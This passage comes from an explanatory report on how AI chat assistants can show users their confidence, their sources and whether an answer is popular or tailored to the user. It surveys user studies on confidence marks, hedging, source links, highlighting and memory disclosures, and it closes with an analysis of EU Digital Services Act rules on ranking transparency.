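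In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied confidence marks and sources through interviews, a survey and an experiment. They first showed mock-ups of a chatbot to eight US users aged 16 to 29. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high confidence", but they disagreed about what the percentage meant.

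Say the woman who asked about acetaminophen gets an answer containing twenty statements, marked "85% confident". On the interviewees' various readings, this could mean:

- **The chance of being right.** About 85 of every 100 answers with this mark are right.
- **The share that is right.** Seventeen of the twenty statements are right, and the maximum dose may be one of the other three.
- **Fidelity to the source.** The answer mostly matches the page it cites, which may itself be wrong or out of date.
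- **Proof of checking.** The system has already verified the answer, so she doesn't need to.

Several interviewees switched between readings during a single interview. The last reading is the most dangerous because it leads users to skip a check that the mark should prompt. A sample of eight young people is too small to show how common each reading is, but developers can't assume that users will settle on the intended one.

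In the survey of 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly, 39 said they never verified a chatbot's answers and 14 said they always did. The rest sometimes checked, most often by searching online or reviewing the chatbot's sources, and seldom by asking the chatbot how confident it was. Even so, 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health advice, and 58% said the same of relationship and family advice. For relationship and family advice, it is often unclear what an 85% chance of being right would mean.

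### High marks on wrong answers

For the experiment, 5,151 US adults each looked at one screenshot of a question and a chatbot's answer. Warren and colleagues compared six displays:

- no indicator
- a label showing high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources with a sentence expressing confidence ("Plant experts agree") or advising the user to double-check.

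The answer was either right or wrong.

| Question | Right version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Water sparingly, keep in indirect sunlight | Water every day, keep in direct sunlight |
| Acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with 4 newtons, without friction | 2 m/s² | 8 m/s² |
| Dose of labetalol for high blood pressure | Start at 100 mg twice a day | Start at 500 mg twice a day |

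Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether its answer was right, and rated it again. The table gives the differences in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and one of 0.8 large.

| Comparison | Before learning the truth | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, right against wrong answers | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Overall impression, right against wrong answers | 0.12 | 2.40 |
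| Trust, largest reliable gap between displays | 0.16 | No significant effect |
| Overall impression, largest reliable gap between displays | 0.20 | No significant effect |

Before they learned the truth, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and the display made little difference. People trusted simple labels and source icons slightly more than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Ordinary users aren't told afterwards whether the chatbot was right, so the first column is the better guide to everyday use.

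High and low confidence marks appeared on both right and wrong answers, so they carried no information about whether an answer was right. A high mark raised an answer's perceived accuracy from 3.62 to 3.77 on a five-point scale, and so did being right instead of wrong. People therefore gave as much weight to the mark as to the content of the answer.

The confidence marks changed how much people trusted the answers but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They could hardly have helped, since the researchers assigned them without regard to whether the answers were right. If every right answer had carried a high mark and every wrong one a low mark, and people had responded in the same way, the gap in perceived accuracy between right and wrong answers would have roughly doubled, to about 0.3 points, which is still small.

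Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when people learned that the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when they learned that it was right. With both cases combined, it fell by 0.57 points after a high confidence mark and by 0.41 after a low one. Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to keep confidence marks conservative. Part of the difference may be that people shown a high mark started with more trust to lose.

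Participants trusted medical answers less than gardening answers, whatever the display. The topic made no significant difference to how much a high confidence mark raised perceived accuracy, although the researchers suggest that confidence marks matter less for medical questions. Participants couldn't click on the sources in a screenshot and had no decision to make, so the experiment can't show what people would gain from checking.

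### Doubt expressed in words

An assistant can also express doubt within the answer itself. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 0% of the time when it began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". The wording can change reliance just as much when the answer is wrong.

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether expressing doubt also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants had help from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four. For two groups, the researchers added doubt to a random half of the AI's answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but...").

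People who saw the AI express doubt in the first person agreed with it less often than those who saw no doubt (74.8% against 80.9%), and more of their own answers were correct (72.8% against 63.9%). Impersonal doubt had weaker effects, which were not significant. People without AI got 74.2% of answers correct, about the same as the first-person group, so in this experiment the doubt mostly undid harm the AI had caused.

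An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. In the first-person group, adding doubt to an answer lowered acceptance of right answers from 92.2% to 89.2% and of wrong answers from 56.4% to 48.0%. The gap grew from about 36 to 41 points, so people became slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Impersonal doubt widened the gap from about 28 to 31 points, but it lowered acceptance of right answers more than first-person doubt did.

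Doubt placed at random could help people tell right answers from wrong ones, likely because it prompted them to look elsewhere. In the first-person group, the share who reported searching the internet themselves rose from 23% to 34% when an answer expressed doubt. People who can't or don't check would not get this benefit.

Even this gain might disappear with a more accurate assistant. If 80 of 100 answers were right and all 100 expressed first-person doubt, the same changes in acceptance would mean that users accepted about 2.4 fewer right answers and about 1.7 fewer wrong ones. To do better, the assistant would have to express doubt mainly when it was likely to be wrong. Kim and colleagues cite research showing that the confidence and doubt language models express often track accuracy poorly.

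### Sources, explanations and contradictions

The clearest evidence for source links comes from Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three clickable sources, some with both and some with neither.

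| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

When answers had no confidence marks or source links, people accepted wrong ones more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible.

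Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones, which is mainly a shift in trust. Sources helped people tell the two apart, so they accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources can still help when the assistant is usually right. If an assistant were right 80% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would end up with correct answers about 65% of the time with sources alone and about 69% with sources and an explanation. The explanation would lead them to accept more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones, and there would be far more right ones.

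Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a source. When people did click, they got the question right 60.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% when they had sources but didn't click. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they clicked and 24.2% if they didn't, so even people who opened a source usually still got the question wrong. The people who chose to click may already have been more careful.

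The sources were all real and relevant, and most of their content appeared accurate. Ordinary users can't count on getting sources this good. In Li and Aral's experiment, links raised trust about as much even when one of them was bad. A link helps people tell good answers from bad ones if it leads to good evidence and they read it.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One answer stated that more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. No explanation for a right answer contained a contradiction, so for these questions every contradiction came with a wrong answer. But Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions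 at random, and those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons.

People can also ignore sources or explanations. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers built on retrieved documents, some participants dismissed or overlooked explanations because they felt they already knew the topic. Their trust also didn't always match the quality of the answer.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

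A single confidence mark covers a whole answer, even though some of its sentences may be sound and others invented. Highlighting is meant to show users which parts to check. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether more detailed uncertainty information helps. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw either an overall score, a score for each step of the reasoning or coloured highlighting on individual words.

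| Display | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
| Overall score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Score for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Highlighted words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Word highlighting made people agree with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. None of the displays reliably changed how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, or how accurate their own final answers were. The apparent harm from the overall score wasn't statistically significant. Scores for each reasoning step had a drawback, and people who saw them opened fewer links and did fewer searches of their own.

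The way the researchers calculated the highlighting may explain why it didn't help. For a word that the model writes as a single token:

uncertainty = 1 − probability of that word

For longer words, the display's uncertainty score was based on the average of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities. If a model had a 60% chance of writing "acetaminophen" and a 40% chance of writing "paracetamol", and each were one token, the display would show 40% uncertainty on "acetaminophen", even though both words name the same drug. If the model then nearly always wrote the same wrong dose, the dose would not be highlighted.

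*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume unhighlighted text has been checked. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting that linked an answer's reasoning to facts in the question tended to make people believe the answer was right. The 63 students in that study judged highlighted answers to arithmetic and reading questions, and they correctly judged 84% of the right answers but only 55% of the wrong ones.

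*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared word highlighting with two simpler methods: adding a disclaimer, and giving guidance without stating the answer outright. The 400 participants solved logic problems from a law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. The study also tested the advice with nothing added.

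The three methods generally reduced over-reliance but also reduced useful reliance, like the warning that prevented 4 errors but lost 16 correct answers. Highlighting had the least effect. The disclaimer improved people's choices about when to rely on the advice, but only on the logic problems. Leaving the answer implicit helped people stick to their own correct judgements in both tasks, but they took considerably longer.

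Other highlighting studies measured what people liked and trusted. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 208 people, who preferred and trusted a design that coloured every phrase by its factuality score. Participants also found it easier to check the answer's accuracy with this design, but that doesn't mean they caught more errors.

An earlier study, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), offers some evidence that factuality scores can correct misplaced trust. People who had rated an answer as accurate despite its errors trusted it less after seeing scores that marked the errors. The researchers wrote the answer and its scores by hand, so the scores marked the errors more reliably than a real system might.

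A developer could also leave out doubtful material. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) found in a study of 148 people that hiding the less factual parts of an answer, or making them vague, led to more trust than the other strategies tested, without lowering the answer's perceived quality. The extra trust is justified if the hidden passages were wrong, but if some were right, users lose correct information without knowing it was there.

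### Why a confidence figure doesn't reveal the basis

Even a well-calibrated confidence figure can't show what an answer is based on. An answer based on a clinical trial and one based on popular belief could each have an 85% chance of being right. Villavicencio and colleagues sort the methods for calculating confidence into three groups, none of which distinguishes evidence from popularity or personal details.

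Some confidence marks are based on the probability that the model will write particular words. If preference training has made the model almost certain to recommend a light laptop, the mark will be close to 100%, even though it reflects raters' tastes.

The second method is to ask the model for a confidence percentage. The model writes this number as it writes any other text, so its training and the user's details can influence the number as well as the answer.

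The third method is to generate several answers and see how well they agree. If the assistant has saved a memory that the woman edits video, that memory may be in the context every time, and ten attempts may all recommend the same 16-inch laptop. Their agreement shows that the recommendation is stable for her, but her neighbour could get an equally stable recommendation for a different machine. A mistake that the model makes every time also looks certain, as *SpanUQ* notes, and a vote among repeated answers has the same problem.

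An assistant would have to answer again without a user's personal details and compare the two answers to find out how much those details mattered. To tell her, it would need a label that states what the answer is based on. If she asks whether to leave her job, "85% confident" doesn't refer to any fact, and may only measure how predictably the model gives that advice.

Asking the assistant to explain its answer doesn't solve the problem. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud, and nine of them treated its explanations as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answers. But these explanations give reasons why an answer might be right, and those reasons may not be what produced it. A model that recommends the light laptop because raters liked such answers can still explain the choice by its weight and battery life.

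## How can an assistant show that an answer is popular or tailored?

An answer can have an accurate confidence mark and working links, and the user may still not know that it depends on other buyers' opinions or on something she typed last spring. Suppose the woman with $1,200 to spend asks about laptops again, and the assistant replies, "The best laptop is the 14-inch model." Two sentences would be enough to show her what that rests on (the details here are invented):

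> In a lab test of ten laptops under $1,200, the 14-inch model ran longest on battery, at 13 hours. It also has the most five-star reviews of the ten, mostly from people who don't edit video. You told me in March that you fly twice a month, so I put it ahead of a 16-inch model that exports video faster.

The first sentence gives a measurement and then a common opinion, and the second gives the part tailored to her. She can look up the test and decide how much the reviewers' opinions matter to her. If she has stopped flying, she knows which laptop to look at instead. Her brother could also see which parts apply to him. But the new answer is about nine times as long as the old one, and people in a hurry will skip most of it.

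OpenAI's rules about keeping facts constant and stating assumptions also support telling users when an answer is popular or tailored. But a model may follow written rules inconsistently, so developers might do better to build some of this information into the display.

### Labels that name the basis

The simplest way to show this would be a line under the answer, such as "Based on battery tests, customer reviews and your travel habits". But if the model writes that line itself, the line is no more reliable than the model's other explanations of its answers.

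The software around the model can log which web pages it retrieved, the order in which a shop listed its laptops, and which personal details it added to the context. The log wouldn't show which of these inputs changed the answer. To find out, the software would have to remove one input at a time and repeat the question several times, because answers also vary by chance. With three inputs, ten runs of each version, including the one with nothing removed, would take 40 replies instead of one.

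Even then, the label would not cover popularity that comes from training. If the model favoured light laptops because raters liked them, the log of a single conversation would not show that. A developer could add a general notice that raters' tastes influence the model, but it would appear under every answer, and people would probably stop reading it.

There seems to be no published experiment on labels that mark AI answers as popular or tailored. The "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues are similar, and they had no clear effect on how many people chose a promoted book.

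In a 2005 study of recommender systems, Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney asked people to rate books based on an explanation of why the system recommended them, then again after looking at the books' details. People who had seen how similar readers rated a book tended to overestimate how much they would like it. Explanations that used keywords from the book's content led to more accurate estimates. A label that emphasises other people's approval could therefore oversell an answer even if the label is true.

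### Counts that name the voters

"90% of users found this helpful" leaves out who voted, how many voted and what they were judging. A better count for a laptop would be "371 of 412 owners said the battery lasted a full working day". That is also 90%, but a shopper who cares about battery life can see that the voters had used the laptop and were judging its battery.

The number of voters matters because small samples are unreliable. If 9 out of 10 randomly sampled users approve, the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. If 900 out of 1,000 approve, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. Both would appear on screen as 90%. Real voters are rarely a random sample, so even the narrow range understates the uncertainty.

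A developer could also hide the vote count from people until they have voted, since Muchnik, Aral and Taylor found that a single early up-vote can lead to more. This would make the votes more independent, but it wouldn't make the voters better informed. For the acetaminophen dose, the number of satisfied users is irrelevant however carefully the developer describes them, and the assistant should leave it out or replace it with a pharmacist's check.

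Nobody seems to have tested whether people use the extra detail. Li and Aral's participants responded even to random percentages, and similar people might give more weight to "371 of 412 owners" even if the owners had judged the keyboard.

### Lists of the memories used

ChatGPT already has a partial version of this design. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, a "Sources" item may appear below a reply that uses personal context. It can show the past chat, saved memory, custom instruction, file or email that contributed to the reply. The user may then be able to open a source, mark it as not relevant, or correct or delete a memory.

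ChatGPT's list of sources may not show every factor behind a reply, according to its help page, though a January release note quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal* (2026) promised that any past chat used for an answer would appear as a source. The separate memory summary, an overview of what ChatGPT may use about someone, can also leave things out.

Two other details on the help page can affect how people read an answer. First, the memory sources don't appear when someone shares a conversation through a link. If the woman sends her brother a link to her laptop advice, he sees the recommendation without the list of personal details behind it, and he is the one most likely to mistake it for general advice. Second, ChatGPT may use memories to write a better web search query. A reply could then cite only genuine public web pages, even though the assistant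 used a memory about her to find them.

The label "Sources" for a list of old chats may also confuse users, because ChatGPT has used the same label for the web pages it cites. A lab test can be evidence that a battery lasts 13 hours, while a chat from March only explains why the assistant thought battery life mattered to this user. Links can raise trust just by being there, and a list of old chats could conceivably do the same.

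The list is most useful when a memory is wrong or out of date. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement of a new memory system, includes an example in which a user who has come home from a trip asks for takeaway food that is still open. The assistant relies on an old memory and begins by giving the time in Singapore, a mistake the user can see at once. But if the assistant used an old figure for her savings when advising her to leave her job, she might never notice unless the reply or the list mentioned it. She may not know that the assistant has saved the figure, since ChatGPT had saved nearly all the memories in Dash and colleagues' study without a detected request from the user.

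No experiment appears to have compared people's decisions with and without such a list. The most likely problem is that few people would open it, just as most participants in Kim and colleagues' study never clicked the source links.

### The tailored answer beside an untailored one

A comparison of answers with and without memory is easier to interpret than a list of memories, because it shows what the memories changed. In one of several examples in OpenAI's announcement, a user asks what they need to buy for automatic flash in underwater photography. Without memory, ChatGPT lists the types of equipment and warns that the exact parts depend on the camera, the housing and the flash. With memory, it recommends a particular trigger for the user's Sony camera and adds that probably no single trigger would work automatically with both of the user's flash models. The personal details make the answer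 specific enough for the user to check against a manufacturer's specifications.

The second example, a plan for a few free days in Singapore, involves taste. The untailored plan includes food markets and offers a beach day on the island of Sentosa. The tailored plan advises skipping Sentosa unless the user wants a beach, and ranks the food markets low because the user dislikes cramped seating when eating alone. Someone who saw only the tailored plan might conclude that the markets aren't very good. Showing both plans makes it obvious that they suit different people.

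OpenAI chose these examples to promote the feature, and they appear in the announcement, not in ordinary replies. To make such a comparison herself, a user can ask the same question in a temporary chat with the "Unpersonalized" option selected. She has to select it before the chat begins, so she must already suspect that her details affect the answer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested pairs like these on 87 people, using questions they had asked ChatGPT and memories from their own lives. For each question, the same model wrote one answer with nine relevant memories in the context and another with none. Participants said which answer they would rather receive. The researchers also varied how strongly they told the model to use the memories.

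| Instruction to the model | Preferred the tailored answer | Preferred the untailored answer | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they would meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant and appropriate | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

With the ordinary instruction in the middle row, an assistant that always tailored its answer would have given people the one they liked less about 42% of the time. An assistant that never tailored would have done so about 39% of the time. This is a reason to let people see both answers, at least when the two differ a lot. The researchers picked the 15 questions per person where memory made the largest difference, and most everyday questions would presumably produce more ties.

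The result also depended on the model. With the ordinary instruction, users preferred Claude Opus 5's tailored answers to its untailored ones by 48.1% to 36.5%, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro they preferred the untailored answers by 59.5% to 30.7%. Automatic judges chose the tailored answers much more often than users did, so a developer who relies on such judges could easily conclude that their memory feature is more popular than it is.

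People's preferences weren't very stable, however. When ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later, they favoured the same answer 68% of the time, and only 59% of the time when they had first called it slightly better. The study also measured what people liked, so it can't show whether seeing a second answer would help them judge accuracy. Given two replies to the question about her job, the woman might pick the one that agrees with her.

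A user who sees tailored and untailored answers side by side could also be misled into blaming her saved memories for a difference that arose by chance. She might also treat the untailored answer as the objective one. That answer leaves out her details, but it still reflects whatever the model learned from raters' preferences.

### Several answers in place of one

An assistant could offer several answers from the start. The best evidence for this comes from *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025), a study of how the wording of a search limits what people learn from it. Someone who searches for "benefits of quitting a job you hate" will mostly find benefits, while someone who fears the worst will search for the risks and find those. Both then have more reason to believe what they already suspected, even though no one has been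 dishonest.

Leung and Urminsky found that asking people to correct for their own narrow searches had limited effect. Broadening the results worked better, and people were more willing to revise their beliefs when the researchers' own search engine and AI chatbot covered more than the query had asked for. The project comprised 21 studies with 9,906 participants, according to Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, a notice for librarians.

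Users don't seem to mind broader results. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that participants rated broad results just as useful and relevant as standard ones. In a survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button on Google.

But changing a belief only helps if the new belief is more accurate. In Biz New Orleans' *Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*, Leung says researchers need to find out when broader results might expose people to more inaccurate content. A person who correctly believes that the maximum dose is 4,000 milligrams gains nothing from an answer that gives equal weight to 6,000.

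*One vs. Many* (2024), by Yoonjoo Lee and colleagues, tested the effect of showing people several AI answers to one question. The 252 participants read one or more passages written by a language model, some of which were inconsistent with each other. The inconsistencies lowered people's opinion of the AI's abilities but improved their understanding of the information. This benefit was clearer with two passages than with three.

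If one model answers three times, the user may take three copies of the same mistake for three opinions. For the woman choosing a laptop, the assistant would do better to recommend one for each criterion: the 14-inch model for battery life, the 16-inch for exporting video, and a cheaper one if price matters most. She then has to decide what she cares about, and she can see that "best" had no single meaning. The assistant should probably also shuffle the order, so that no laptop benefits from always being listed first.

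For the job question, each answer could differently weigh security against another year of work she can't stand. These answers would be much like the replies without a verdict that Cheng and colleagues tested. People in that study slightly preferred the replies with a verdict, so some users will find a set of alternatives evasive.

### Do warnings improve judgement?

A warning takes less work than any of these displays, because the developer can write it once. An experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, published in February 2026, shows that a warning can have a large effect, though that effect may have little to do with better judgement. In the experiment, ChatGPT tried to correct people's economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves.

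Before the conversation, one group read nothing about bias. Another read a general notice that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to prevent it, and that people should treat them as helpful tools instead of final authorities. A third read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The last group read the same warning with details of the political donations and statements of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

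People's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 when they saw no warning, by 0.93 points after the shorter partisan warning, and by 0.86 points after the longer one. The two warnings therefore reduced persuasion by 23% and 28%, respectively. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the belief entirely, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer warning. The general notice made no detectable difference.

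These results don't show better judgement, because ChatGPT only argued for the view held by most academic economists. The partisan warnings made people less likely to accept good arguments. The warnings could still be worthwhile if they reduced acceptance of bad arguments even more, but the study didn't test a chatbot that used bad arguments to mislead people.

There is also reason to doubt that they would. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Republicans that the model leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, although the model and its instructions were the same. They used only true statements and real photographs, but chose them according to the reader's party. A warning chosen that way depends on who is reading and gives no information about whether the next argument is sound.

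The conversations suggest that the longer warning may have done some good. People who had read it wrote more and argued more, and there was little sign that they simply dismissed what ChatGPT wrote. A careful reader should argue back when an adviser is biased. Afterwards, though, they trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less.

A more useful warning would describe the answer on the screen, such as the fact that it gives three arguments for leaving a job and none for staying. To test this, researchers could have the chatbot argue for true claims in half the conversations and false claims in the other half, and show the warning only when the reply is one-sided.

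### What EU law requires

The European Union already has rules on explaining rankings, chiefly in its Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and search engines. Under Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 27 Recommender system transparency*, platforms that recommend or rank information must describe the main parameters in their terms and conditions, including which criteria matter most and why. If users can choose how the information is ordered, the platform must make that option easy to access from the ranked list.

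According to Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, very large platforms and search engines must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. In EU data protection law, profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone's interests, behaviour or similar traits.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, the first AI chatbot to be classified this way (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI declared 159.1 million users (PPC Land, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). The added duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026 and the law firm Slaughter and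 May puts it in January 2027 (*ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026), so Article 38 doesn't yet bind ChatGPT in early December 2026.

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act may not apply to an assistant designated as a search engine. PPC Land writes that a designated search engine must disclose its ranking parameters, but *DSA decoded #10*, by the law firm Freshfields, says Article 27's disclosure duty doesn't apply to search engines. Freshfields' reading fits the article's text, which names only online platforms.

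Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that ChatGPT is also partly a platform, because users can publish customised versions of it, called custom GPTs, for others to use. If the Commission accepted this argument, Article 27 could apply to some of the service, most naturally to how ChatGPT ranks custom GPTs. It is much less clear that the duty would extend to a paragraph in which ChatGPT recommends a laptop.

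Article 38 is similarly uncertain. The DSA text from the Council of the EU (2022) defines a recommender system as one that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information. But Article 38 also covers search engines, so lawyers could dispute which parts of a search engine count and whether writing a new answer prioritises information. If it does, an assistant's memory looks very much like profiling. ChatGPT's memory switch and unpersonalised chats might then already meet much of the requirement. These controls let users avoid tailoring but don't show them when an answer has been tailored.

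Since 2022, EU consumer law has required sites that let consumers search for products from different sellers to explain the main parameters behind the ranking and their relative importance. Search engines are exempt from this rule, but the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019 requires them to publish their main ranking parameters. Pinsent Masons' *Recommender systems* notes that the DSA's rules for platforms closely resemble that regulation's.

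The two rules complement each other, so an assistant that compares laptops from several shops should arguably fall under one or the other. It is unclear, however, whether regulators will apply them to chat replies. According to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), by February 2026 no court had interpreted the DSA's definition of a search engine for generative AI, and the 2019 regulation's definition is almost identical. In November 2025, the Commission also proposed repealing that regulation.

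Paid rankings are a simpler case, because consumer law forbids hiding payment for a higher place in search results. According to Slaughter and May, OpenAI has stated that advertisements in ChatGPT are labelled and kept separate from the answers, and do not influence them.

The DSA's broader duties could matter more in the long run. Very large search engines must assess and reduce the risks their systems pose to matters such as public health and elections. The law suggests several measures, including changing the interface to give users more information. This could include a label for tailored answers, though the law doesn't require one. Approved researchers can also request data to study these risks. The same duties may come to cover other assistants besides ChatGPT. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* (2026) argues that the Commission looks at what a service does, so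 any assistant with live web search and enough European users is a candidate.

The disclosure rules all require a general description of the ranking system. An assistant could comply by listing "price, customer reviews and your past activity" on a single page for all users. The woman could read the whole page without learning that her remark in March about flying had determined which laptop the assistant told her to buy.
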